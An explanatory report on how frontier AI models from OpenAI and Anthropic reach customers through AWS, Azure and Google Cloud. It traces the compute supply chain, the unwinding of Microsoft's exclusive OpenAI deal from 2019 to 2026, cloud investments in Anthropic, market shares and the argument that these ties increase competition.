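# Frontier AI models on several clouds and the concentration of AI compute supply

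## How a frontier model gets from the chip factory to the customer

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that can train one include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both sell their models to businesses directly and through the three largest cloud providers: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A cloud provider owns data centres and rents out computing power and software over the internet. These three major clouds also rent compute to the developers. Compute means the chips, data centres and power needed to train and run AI models. The clouds' parent companies have invested billions of dollars in OpenAI or Anthropic, and all three build their own AI models.

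Every major cloud has offered models from both OpenAI and Anthropic since October 2026, when Google Cloud added OpenAI's. Customers therefore have more places to buy a given model than they had a year earlier, but the compute that runs the models still comes from a few suppliers. People who study the industry disagree about which of these facts matters more.

### From machines to data centres

The supply chain begins with the machines that make chips. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon disc called a wafer, and other machines lay down thin films of material and etch parts of them away. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan build much of the other equipment.

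Chip fabrication uses those machines to turn a blank wafer into processors, in several hundred steps over roughly three months. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates most of the world's advanced AI chips. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States run competing factories.

An AI processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can deliver numbers to it. High-bandwidth memory eases that limit by stacking memory chips and connecting the layers with thousands of vertical wires, which lets far more data through per second. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it. Advanced packaging then mounts the processor and several memory stacks side by side on a shared base full of fine wiring, so that data has only millimetres to travel. TSMC also does much of this packaging, and the specialists ASE and Amkor do some of it.

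Most companies that design AI chips own no factories. They design the circuits, order the chips from manufacturers and sell them. Nvidia is the largest by a wide margin, and AMD is its main direct rival. The cloud providers have also developed their own AI chips to use in place of Nvidia's: Google has the TPU (tensor processing unit), Amazon has Trainium and Microsoft has Maia. Google now also sells complete TPU systems to other data centre operators, and those sales contributed meaningfully to Google Cloud's growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

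A data centre operator installs thousands of chips in racks, connects them with fast networks, and supplies electricity and cooling. A cloud provider then divides the capacity and rents it out. Oracle does this on a large scale alongside the major clouds, as do younger firms that specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, known in the industry as neoclouds.

Next, the developer uses compute to produce model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so OpenAI and Anthropic keep those of their frontier models secret. Customers, such as banks and software companies, send requests to a data centre that holds a copy of the weights, and they receive only the answers.

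### Training, inference and the reasons to rent

Developers need compute for two jobs. The first, training, produces the weights. The developer starts with more or less random weights, runs text through the model, measures how far its predictions were from the words that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later rounds of training reward good answers and completed tasks. The chips in a training run have to share their adjustments constantly, so a developer wants tens of thousands of them in one place, or in a few closely linked places, for weeks or months.

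Inference is running the trained model, whose weights no longer change, to answer requests. The model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the chips have to read weights from memory again for each new token. That is why memory takes up two stages of the chip supply chain. One copy of a hypothetical model with one trillion weights of one byte each fills 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's B300, a chip from 2025, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so at least four are needed just to hold that copy. A developer with millions of users runs many copies.

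Inference is easier to move than training, because any data centre with a copy of the weights and free chips can take a request. Prices reflect this. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026), customers pay less per token for OpenAI models if they let AWS send their requests to any region in the world than if they keep them in one region.

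Renting computing capacity has practical advantages for a developer, although it could in principle build all of its own data centres. A large site can take years to plan, build and connect to the power grid, whereas new models now arrive within months of each other. A builder also pays up front for chips that lose value as better ones appear. Cloud providers already have sites, power contracts and standing orders with the chip designers. They also have many tenants, so they can find another use for machines that one developer leaves idle. This last advantage is smaller for a developer that has signed a purchase commitment, a promise to buy a minimum amount of compute, because it must often pay for that amount even if it doesn't use it.

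A young company could also get the money to pay for compute from the cloud provider that rented it out. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes deals in which developers got discounted compute and promised to spend a large portion of the cloud provider's investment on that provider's services.

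Elon Musk's xAI built its own large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, instead of relying on rented ones. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in 2026 and began renting out computing power the same year. SpaceX already has about 3% of the world cloud market, according to figures from the market research firm Synergy Research Group reported by TelecomTV.

### Buying a model through a cloud account

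A business can sign up for GPT or Claude directly with OpenAI or Anthropic, but many prefer to go through a cloud provider they already use. Each major cloud has a catalogue of models: Amazon Bedrock on AWS, Microsoft Foundry on Azure and Model Garden on Google Cloud. The customer picks a model, an administrator switches it on, and the customer's software sends requests to it through an API, an interface that lets one program call another.

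Customers usually pay by the token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens (what the customer sends) and $40 per million output tokens (what the model writes). A request with 10,000 tokens of documents and a 1,000-token answer costs 8 cents for input and 4 cents for output, or 12 cents in total. A company that makes a million such requests a month pays $120,000, so the billing method matters to its finance department.

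According to Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026), customers can buy access to OpenAI's models through Google Cloud Marketplace. Their usage appears on the same invoice as everything else they rent from Google and counts toward their existing spending commitments. Large companies often commit to spending a minimum amount with a cloud provider over a set period in return for a discount. Suppose a retailer has committed $10 million to Google Cloud but has found a use for only $7 million. If it buys GPT through Google Cloud, the purchase comes out of the remaining $3 million, whereas if it buys from OpenAI directly, it pays OpenAI and still owes Google the $3 million. The retailer may well buy through Google even if the prices are identical. Google also offers a savings plan that lowers token costs across several developers' models for customers who commit to a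 monthly sum.

Access controls are the other attraction. A company's cloud account already records which employees and programs may use which services, and the same rules apply to models in the catalogue. AWS says that use of OpenAI models appears in the customer's ordinary logs, with counts of requests, tokens and errors, and that cost reports break down spending by model. A hospital or bank that has spent years getting its cloud set-up past auditors can add a model without adopting a new supplier's sign-in system and records.

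The cloud provider usually keeps a share of each sale, called the channel fee. Sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds brought in 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to the company's stock market filing, cited in CNA's *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud*.

### Who operates the model

Two customers who buy the same model through the same cloud can have different companies handling their data, depending on which company operates the service. The cloud provider operates it in cloud-run hosting, while in developer-run hosting the developer operates it and the cloud provider handles accounts and billing.

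AWS sells both a cloud-run and a developer-run version of Claude. Claude on Amazon Bedrock is the cloud-run version, in which AWS processes the customer's data inside its own security boundary, meaning the systems that AWS controls and secures. Claude Platform on AWS is the developer-run version. Verdict reported when it became generally available that Anthropic runs the service and processes the data outside that boundary, while the customer still signs in with AWS credentials, gets an AWS invoice and finds its activity in AWS's audit log. Claude Platform gives customers Anthropic's full set of tools, including test versions of new features, and access to new models on the day of release. Bedrock suits companies whose rules require their data to stay within AWS's infrastructure.

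Google Cloud moved to the same two options in October 2026. In *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud*, Gerstenhaber (2026) announced a version of Claude that Anthropic manages, alongside the existing version that Google manages within its own boundary. OpenAI's models on Google Cloud are cloud-run so far. They run on dedicated Google infrastructure, and every request passes through an isolated gateway, according to Mynavi News' *Google Cloud、OpenAIモデルを提供開始* (2026). The form of hosting also affects which company can watch for misuse.

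### Which models are on sale where

Announcements from September to November 2026 show fairly clearly how the two developers released their models. GPT-6 Astra came to Azure first. Sweetman and Moneypenny (2026) announced in *GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September that Microsoft would begin with a limited-access programme. The model went on general sale at AWS five days later, judging by the date of AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). OpenAI announced the Google Cloud arrangement on 21 October, and Google offered the model in a private preview to selected business customers.

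Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a simpler launch. It was available on all three major clouds from the start, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Microsoft (2026) announced it for Foundry on 9 November, its release day. AWS offered it the same day in both cloud-run and developer-run form, according to Libnanews' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

Google's Gemini models are the exception. The News International's *OpenAI partners with Google Cloud to sell flagship AI models to enterprises* described Google Cloud as the only one of the largest clouds with all three main closed model families, those whose developers keep the weights private. AWS and Azure both sell GPT and Claude, so they lack only Gemini. According to Zawya's *Oracle to offer Google’s Gemini models to customers*, Oracle, a smaller rival, agreed with Google in 2025 to offer Gemini through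 its own cloud, starting with Gemini 2.5, and to let customers pay with their existing Oracle credits.

| Developer and model | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | General sale from 8 September 2026 | Limited access at first, from 3 September 2026 | Private preview, announced 21 October 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 | From 9 November 2026 | From 9 November 2026 | From launch, November 2026 |
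| Google: Gemini | Not sold | Not sold | Sold (also on Oracle's cloud) |

A model listed in a cloud provider's catalogue may still be unavailable to some customers. Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass a verification programme. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Availability can also depend on region. InfoQ (2026) reported that in June 2026 AWS offered GPT-5.5 from only one region, in Ohio, while the cheaper GPT-5.4 was also available in Oregon and in a region for government customers.

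### How large the major clouds are

AWS had 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2026, Azure 19% and Google Cloud 16%, according to Synergy figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Oracle and the Chinese company Alibaba followed with 4% each. The figures that still circulate most widely, 28% for AWS, 21% for Azure and 14% for Google Cloud, are from the first quarter of 2026. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gives the same numbers for that quarter.

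Google has gained market share almost entirely from the other two. In the third quarter of 2025 the three held 29%, 20% and 13%, or 62% in total. A year later they held 61% of a market that had grown by 55% to $168 billion a quarter. The neoclouds and other newcomers are growing fast, but so far they have taken little market share from the three leaders as a group.

AWS and Azure have larger shares in Europe than worldwide, at about 30% and 25%, according to European Commission data in TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. The article does not date the European figures, but the worldwide shares it compares them with, 28% and 21%, match the first quarter of 2026, so the European figures are probably from about then.

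These numbers measure cloud revenue, not AI compute. Synergy counts revenue from rented infrastructure, the software platforms that run on it, and private clouds that a provider hosts for one customer. AI-specific services make up only around a third of that total, according to TelecomTV. The total also leaves out the chips that Google uses to train Gemini or run its search engine, because that use brings in no cloud revenue. A provider's share of the world's AI chips could therefore be well above or below its share of the cloud market.

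### Four roles in one relationship

A cloud provider can be an AI developer's investor, supplier, seller and competitor at once. Amazon is all four to Anthropic. It has invested in the company, rents it compute, sells Claude through AWS and has its own model family, Nova.

Suppose a company spends $100 on Claude through Bedrock. Amazon keeps its channel fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic uses some of its income to rent compute from AWS, so part of the money returns to Amazon. If sales like this one raise Anthropic's value, Amazon's shares in Anthropic are also worth more. But if the customer had chosen Amazon's own Nova model instead, Amazon would have kept the whole $100. Whether Amazon gains more from selling Claude than Nova depends on the size of the fee, the rent and the shareholding.

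The same pattern holds for Microsoft with OpenAI and for Google with Anthropic. FTC staff counted publicly reported investments through January 2025 of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. Staff also noted that all three cloud providers develop their own generative AI products. They said the partnerships could give the providers technical and business information about a developer, including its customers' usage, that they might use to build competing products.

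Cloud companies do not always combine the roles of supplier, seller, competitor and shareholder in their dealings with an AI developer. Google supplies OpenAI with computing capacity under a 2025 deal, now sells its models, and competes with it in AI products and search. CNA describes these three roles but mentions no shareholding.

AI developers have also begun to compete with the established clouds. A business that buys Claude directly from Anthropic and builds its software on Anthropic's tools is buying something it might otherwise have rented from AWS or Azure. Haranas reported that Synergy now ranks Anthropic among the world's ten largest cloud providers, with 2% of the market, and puts OpenAI's share at about 1%. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, describes the AI developers as "both partners and competitors" of the established clouds.

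## How exclusive cloud deals gave way to sale on every major cloud

In 2019, OpenAI agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft gave up this exclusivity in stages, through agreements with OpenAI in January 2025, October 2025 and April 2026. Google Cloud was the last major cloud to start selling OpenAI's models, a little over seven years after the 2019 agreement. Anthropic had less exclusivity to undo because two competing cloud providers were among its investors from early on.

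### The first investments

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. GeekWire reported that OpenAI had used Azure since 2016 but had also worked with Google. According to Microsoft (2019), the two companies would jointly build supercomputers for AI, OpenAI would move its services to Azure, and Microsoft would become its preferred partner for turning the technology into products.

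Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote in the announcement that the company's research required a lot of capital for computing power (OpenAI, 2019). He said that building a product was the most obvious way to cover the cost but would have changed the company's focus, so OpenAI would license some of its technology instead.

Microsoft invested again in 2021. In January 2023 it made what OpenAI (2023) described as a multi-year, multi-billion-dollar investment, and Azure remained the exclusive provider for all of OpenAI's research, products and API. Microsoft (2023) planned to put OpenAI's models into its own consumer and business software, and sold other companies direct access to them through an Azure service.

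Under the exclusive deal, OpenAI could rent compute only from Microsoft, and Azure was the only cloud that sold OpenAI's models, although businesses could also sign up with OpenAI directly. Selling the models exclusively brought Microsoft customers it might not otherwise have had. According to The Next Web, the software company Superhuman (formerly Grammarly) went to Microsoft for AI services because no other cloud had OpenAI's models.

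Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic, and by 2025 both were selling Claude. In the FTC staff's count for January 2025, Amazon's investment was about three times as large as Google's, although Amazon had apparently not yet paid all of the $8 billion it had promised. According to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to US securities regulators, Amazon invested the $8 billion between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025. It bought convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

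### OpenAI finds other suppliers of compute

Microsoft first relaxed its exclusive deal with OpenAI on 21 January 2025, when it replaced its exclusivity on new computing capacity with a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). When OpenAI needed more capacity, Microsoft would have the first chance to provide it, and OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft declined. Microsoft also let OpenAI build its own capacity, mainly for research and training, and OpenAI made a large new commitment to buy from Azure. OpenAI's API stayed exclusive to Azure. Through 2030, Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's technology, and the two companies would keep sharing revenue with each other.

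OpenAI soon had several other suppliers. It joined SoftBank and Oracle in Stargate, a $500 billion programme to build data centres, and signed multi-billion-dollar contracts with CoreWeave. It also agreed terms with Google in May 2025 after months of talks, according to The Star's *OpenAI lists Google as cloud partner amid growing demand for computing capacity* (2025). By July OpenAI listed Google among its suppliers. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands cloud partnerships, taps Google for ChatGPT infrastructure in multiple countries* reported that Google's machines would run ChatGPT and the API in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom.

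Microsoft had said in January that the API ran on Azure, so the use of Google's machines for it is a little surprising. Microsoft may have agreed to an exception, or the exclusivity may have limited which cloud could sell the API more strictly than whose chips could run it. In either case, Google Cloud customers still couldn't buy GPT from Google.

### The October 2025 agreement

The next change came when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. A non-profit had governed the company since its founding, and investors in its commercial arm could earn only capped profits. OpenAI turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It needed Microsoft's support, and the two companies renegotiated their partnership at the same time.

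OpenAI (2025) put Microsoft's stake in the new company at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft kept its exclusive rights to use OpenAI's models and products, which now ran through 2032. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, so OpenAI could rent compute from anyone. OpenAI could also develop products with other companies. APIs developed this way had to stay on Azure, but other products could run on any cloud. US national security agencies could buy API access through whichever cloud they used. For all other customers, the API remained exclusive to Azure until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI).

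OpenAI publicly defined AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. Fortune reported that under the earlier contract OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried it would announce AGI early to get out of the partnership. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any announcement of AGI. Microsoft's licence now also covered models built after AGI, so an announcement would no longer cut it off from OpenAI's best technology. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI itself, alone or with other partners.

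Two more deals followed within weeks. In early November, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract for AWS capacity, including hundreds of thousands of Nvidia processors, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI, Amazon strike $38 billion deal for ChatGPT maker to use AWS*. AWS still couldn't sell OpenAI's frontier models.

Later that month Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. As part of the deal, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of compute from Azure. Business Standard (2025) described the deal as part of Microsoft's effort to diversify its AI strategy. The investments lifted Anthropic's valuation to around $350 billion, from $183 billion in September.

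### Amazon invests in OpenAI

Amazon and OpenAI signed a confidentiality agreement in May 2023, four months before Amazon's first investment in Anthropic. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's right of first refusal and the ban on joint products probably help explain why a larger deal between Amazon and OpenAI took almost three years.

Amazon and OpenAI announced a deal on 27 February 2026. Under the terms described in OpenAI (2026), Amazon would invest $50 billion, starting with $15 billion. OpenAI would expand its $38 billion AWS contract by $100 billion over eight years and use about 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. AWS would also become the only outside cloud to sell Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Microsoft still held its earlier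 exclusive right when Amazon obtained this one.

Amazon could buy the remaining $35 billion of shares at any time, and had to buy them if OpenAI went public or reached a milestone that the companies kept secret. That obligation would end if the two companies ended their collaboration agreement. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the final $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI had not gone public by then, and Amazon gave no reason for paying.

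The $50 billion was the largest part of a funding round in which Nvidia and SoftBank invested $30 billion each. OpenAI closed the round at $122 billion and a valuation of $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

### A dispute over what counted as an API

Amazon and OpenAI also planned to build a Stateful Runtime Environment, which AWS would sell through Bedrock. The word "stateful" matters because of Microsoft's contract. A stateless API keeps nothing between requests, so the customer's software has to resend any earlier conversation the model needs. A stateful service keeps the conversation, the files and the record of finished steps, which helps an agent that works on a task for hours.

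Microsoft and OpenAI addressed this in a joint statement OpenAI (2026) published the same day as the Amazon deal. Azure remained the exclusive cloud for stateless APIs, including stateless requests from OpenAI's work with Amazon. Frontier would continue to run on Azure even when AWS sold it. The companies added that their agreement had always allowed partnerships like the one with Amazon.

The distinction is clear in principle but looks hard to apply. An agent with memory of its earlier work still sends the model one request after another, and each looks much like an ordinary API call. Under the October agreement, a joint product that was an API belonged on Azure, so a lot of money depended on how the companies classified the new service.

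In March 2026 Microsoft was reportedly considering legal action over the Amazon deal, according to Windows Central's *The work we’re doing together remains ambitious*. A month later Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract again. Marketing Edge reported that the new terms addressed the legal tension between them.

### The April 2026 agreement

Microsoft published the main terms on 27 April. The most important term for customers allowed OpenAI to offer all its products on any cloud. It no longer mattered whether a product was stateful or whether it was an API.

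Azure kept a head start. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products ship first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". This is a form of parity clause, a contract term that bars a developer from offering its model elsewhere earlier or on better terms than on the partner's cloud. Read literally, the exception applies only if Microsoft both cannot support the capabilities and chooses not to. Windows Central and The Next Web both paraphrased it with "or" in place of "and", which would let OpenAI launch elsewhere first whenever Microsoft declined to support a product. The published terms don't include a minimum head start, and for GPT-6 Astra it was five days.

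Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can license the same technology to other companies, including Microsoft's competitors.

Microsoft also no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share through 2030 at the same percentage as before, which The Next Web put at 20, but only up to a total cap. Under the October agreement, these payments would have stopped once the expert panel verified AGI. They now continue regardless of how far OpenAI's technology has advanced.

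The Next Web concluded that the companies had removed the AGI clause altogether. In its summary, Microsoft mentions technological progress only in connection with the revenue share, but reaching AGI would have changed little by then, because Azure had lost its exclusive right to the API and the licence already covered later models. One possible exception is Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. In October the companies had agreed that this access would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first, and Microsoft didn't mention it in April.

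| Agreement | Where OpenAI may rent compute | Which clouds may sell its API | Microsoft's licence | Revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Elsewhere if Microsoft declines | Azure only | Through 2030 | In both directions, through 2030 |
| October 2025 | Anywhere | Azure only, except for US national security customers | Exclusive, through 2032 | Until experts verify AGI |
| April 2026 | Anywhere | Any cloud, but products ship first on Azure | Non-exclusive, through 2032 | From OpenAI to Microsoft only, through 2030, with a cap |

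### Anthropic's investors add to their stakes

In April 2026, Amazon also invested another $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and offered up to $20 billion more, tied to "certain commercial milestones". According to Amazon's release, carried by Zawya, Anthropic committed to spending over $100 billion on AWS technology over the next ten years in return for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity.

According to Amazon's quarterly report, Anthropic could draw none of the $20 billion at first. The money becomes available in portions as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of computing capacity, and Anthropic then decides whether to take it. Anthropic can use the money to pay for that capacity. In exchange, Amazon gets convertible notes, or ordinary shares once Anthropic is a listed company. The offer expires 30 months after the listing.

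Amazon also had an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's later funding rounds, which would reduce the $20 billion by the same amount. It probably used that option almost immediately. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* reported that Amazon invested $10 billion in the second quarter, twice the initial sum. That brought Amazon's total investment in Anthropic to $18 billion.

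At the end of March 2026, Amazon valued its earlier investment in Anthropic, shares and notes it had bought for $8 billion, at about $74 billion. Most of that was a gain on paper, but it gave Amazon a strong interest in Anthropic's success on any cloud, including Google's and Microsoft's.

The investment Microsoft had promised in November 2025 led to a wider release of Claude on Azure. Microsoft had offered the models there in preview, and in 2026 it opened them to all Azure customers, starting with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Verdict reported that customers could choose between a version hosted in Azure's data centres and one hosted on Anthropic's infrastructure, where some features arrive earlier. Anthropic operates the service and processes the data even when the models run on Azure's machines. Customers still get one Azure bill and can count the cost toward their spending commitments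 with Microsoft.

### OpenAI's models go on sale elsewhere

AWS began selling OpenAI's models the day after Microsoft published the new terms. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) announced three products for selected customers on 28 April: OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.5, its best at the time; Codex, its coding agent; and Managed Agents, a new name for the stateful service the companies had planned in February. AWS later opened the models and Codex to all customers without requiring a licence for each employee, according to HKU SPACE's *OpenAI models and Codex on Amazon Bedrock are now generally available*.

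Oracle followed in June, when OpenAI (2026) announced that Oracle's customers would be able to spend Oracle credits they had already bought on OpenAI's models and Codex.

Google Cloud began offering OpenAI's models in October, in a private preview that included GPT-6 Astra and two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Customers could also connect Codex to Google's platform so that Google processed its requests. Help Net Security reported that Google planned to add the models to its business assistant and to Antigravity, its coding tool, both of which compete with OpenAI's products.

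### Why the companies did it

OpenAI's need for compute came up at almost every stage, and was the reason for its first Microsoft deal in 2019. Windows Central reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later complained that Microsoft couldn't supply enough compute. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, told Bloomberg in April 2026 that demand for AI services still exceeded the supply of computing power, and that OpenAI would gladly take more capacity from AWS for years to come. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar reason for his company's deal with Amazon that month.

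The order of events supports Garman, though he sells computing power and so had an interest in describing it as scarce. OpenAI gained permission to use other companies' machines fifteen months before it gained permission to sell its models on their clouds. It was renting from both Google and AWS well before either could offer OpenAI's frontier models to customers. If sales had been the more urgent problem, OpenAI would probably have pressed for sales rights first.

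By 2026 sales had become urgent too, because many large companies wanted models inside the cloud they already used. Garman said customers had asked AWS for OpenAI's models "for a really long time". In an internal memo that leaked shortly before the April agreement, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote that the Microsoft partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". She added that demand since the Amazon deal had been staggering. TechRadar's *Google Cloud incorpora modelos de OpenAI a su catálogo de inteligencia artificial* reports that Brockman gave a similar reason in October for offering the models on Google Cloud, saying OpenAI wanted them to be available where customers were already building their software.

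Anthropic's revenue is better evidence than any of these statements. Almost half of it came through Amazon's and Google's clouds in 2025, when OpenAI could not sell its frontier models on either. Some of those customers would no doubt have bought Claude directly from Anthropic if necessary, but OpenAI was still absent from two clouds where its closest competitor did a lot of business.

OpenAI also needed the money. According to The Next Web, the Wall Street Journal reported on the day of the April agreement that OpenAI had missed several of its own targets for revenue and users. OpenAI disputed the gloomy picture, but it had promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute. Selling through AWS gave it access to more cloud customers than any other provider has.

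The cloud providers had their own reasons for the change. Amazon gained a second major developer, after Anthropic, that would use its Trainium chips. Google wanted customers to see its cloud as a neutral platform with many models to choose from, according to Hindustan Times. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said it welcomed any model popular with software developers.

Microsoft gave up the most. Its brief public explanation was that the April changes would make the partnership simpler and more predictable, but the terms suggest it also had a financial reason. Microsoft still owns a large part of OpenAI and receives a share of its revenue, including revenue from sales through other clouds. If sales on AWS bring OpenAI $100, OpenAI owes Microsoft $20, until its payments reach the cap. Microsoft would often earn more if the same customer bought on Azure, but it earns nothing from a company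 that refuses to leave AWS and buys Claude there instead.

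## The case that these ties increase competition

The cloud companies and the developers they finance say their deals have made AI more competitive. A trade association and a think tank have told regulators the same. They argue that a frontier model costs billions of dollars to develop, so fewer independent developers would exist without wealthy backers. They also argue that once every major cloud sells those developers' models, a customer can replace one model with another without changing cloud. In their view, a cloud provider that sells rival models then has to improve its own, and a developer with several backers can bargain with each for better terms.

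Most people who make this argument work or speak for companies that profit from the deals. Accounts, contracts and usage data are a better test of the argument than their statements.

### Money for independent developers

In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined whether Amazon's investment in Anthropic amounted to a merger. According to CRN's *Amazon ‘Disappointed’ In Anthropic AI Partnership Investigation*, Amazon replied that generative AI had so far offered customers largely one successful option and that Anthropic was becoming an alternative. Amazon added that "companies like Anthropic need access to a substantial amount of capital".

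Microsoft has made a similar argument. When the CMA decided not to investigate Microsoft's deal with the French developer Mistral, the company called investment and partnership essential to new AI firms (Fortune, 2024). In January 2025, after FTC staff raised concerns about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the company's deputy general counsel, Rima Alaily, said the partnership had led to a wave of investment that created thousands of start-ups (Bloomberg, *Microsoft-OpenAI Partnership Raises Antitrust Concerns, FTC Says*, 2025).

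Anthropic's accounts support the point about capital. The company had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of more than $8 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), so its sales covered little more than a third of its costs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reported that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. It was making an operating profit by the second quarter of that year, but it could hardly have reached that point without several years of outside funding.

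CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, told the CMA that a cloud company has reason to fund a developer it competes with, because developers buy compute and their models lead other businesses to buy more cloud services. It added that a more varied and competitive AI market increases the size of the market for those services. Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud described the same effect in an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian on AI Competition, Agents, and Tariffs*, saying that Google's strength in AI "helps bring other products along with it".

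This shows that developers need a great deal of money, but not that the money has to come from a cloud provider. xAI built its own data centres, although few founders are as rich as Elon Musk, and OpenAI also raised money from SoftBank and Nvidia. The argument for these ties is probably strongest for the early deals, when a developer had little revenue to show other investors and a cloud company could supply both cash and chips.

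### Changing model without changing cloud

Google Cloud presents itself as an open platform. In an October 2026 announcement, carried in Portuguese by JC's *Google Cloud expande a escolha e flexibilidade* (2026), it told customers that they could switch models according to performance, response time and cost, with no technical lock-in and no separate contract for each model developer. Google Cloud's catalogue holds more than 200 models. Kurian told Kantrowitz a year and a half earlier that Google bases its selection "on what customers want." His staff monitor public rankings and what software developers are using.

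Suppose an insurer sorts its claims with Claude on Google Cloud. If it has access to the OpenAI preview, it can send the same claims to GPT-6 Luna for a week, compare the errors and the cost, and keep whichever model does better. Under Microsoft's old exclusive deal, the insurer would have needed an account with Azure or OpenAI and probably a new security review before testing. The insurer still has to run the test, as Help Net Security pointed out, because a model that does well on one company's work may do badly on another's.

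Developers also gain customers through these ties. Anthropic's prospectus, as Reuters reported, says that the clouds' sales networks and existing customers give it a reach that "would be difficult for any single organization to directly replicate". Cloud partnerships brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Some of those customers could have found Claude without a cloud provider, but a young company would have grown more slowly if it had to win over banks and hospitals one by one.

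Google lets customers choose among models, but within a set of Google products that work best together. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that at the company's conference in April 2026, Kurian offered customers "an integrated stack with the freedom to choose" chips and models.

### What usage and prices show

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best economic evidence, using data from Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software makers access to hundreds of models through one interface. Between January and December 2025, the number of models on offer rose from 253 to 651, and the number of companies creating them rose from 43 to 85. The price of performance equal to that of the best 2023 models has fallen about a thousandfold.

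A model also usually held first place for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in the year. Two of those three companies rent compute from a major cloud or own one, so the ties have at least not prevented the leader from changing.

Other findings in the same study are less helpful to the argument. Most of the new companies released open models, whose weights anyone can download, while the number of companies making closed models hardly changed. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability, yet they handled less than 30% of the tokens. Customers evidently value something about closed models that test scores don't measure, and cloud deals matter most for closed models.

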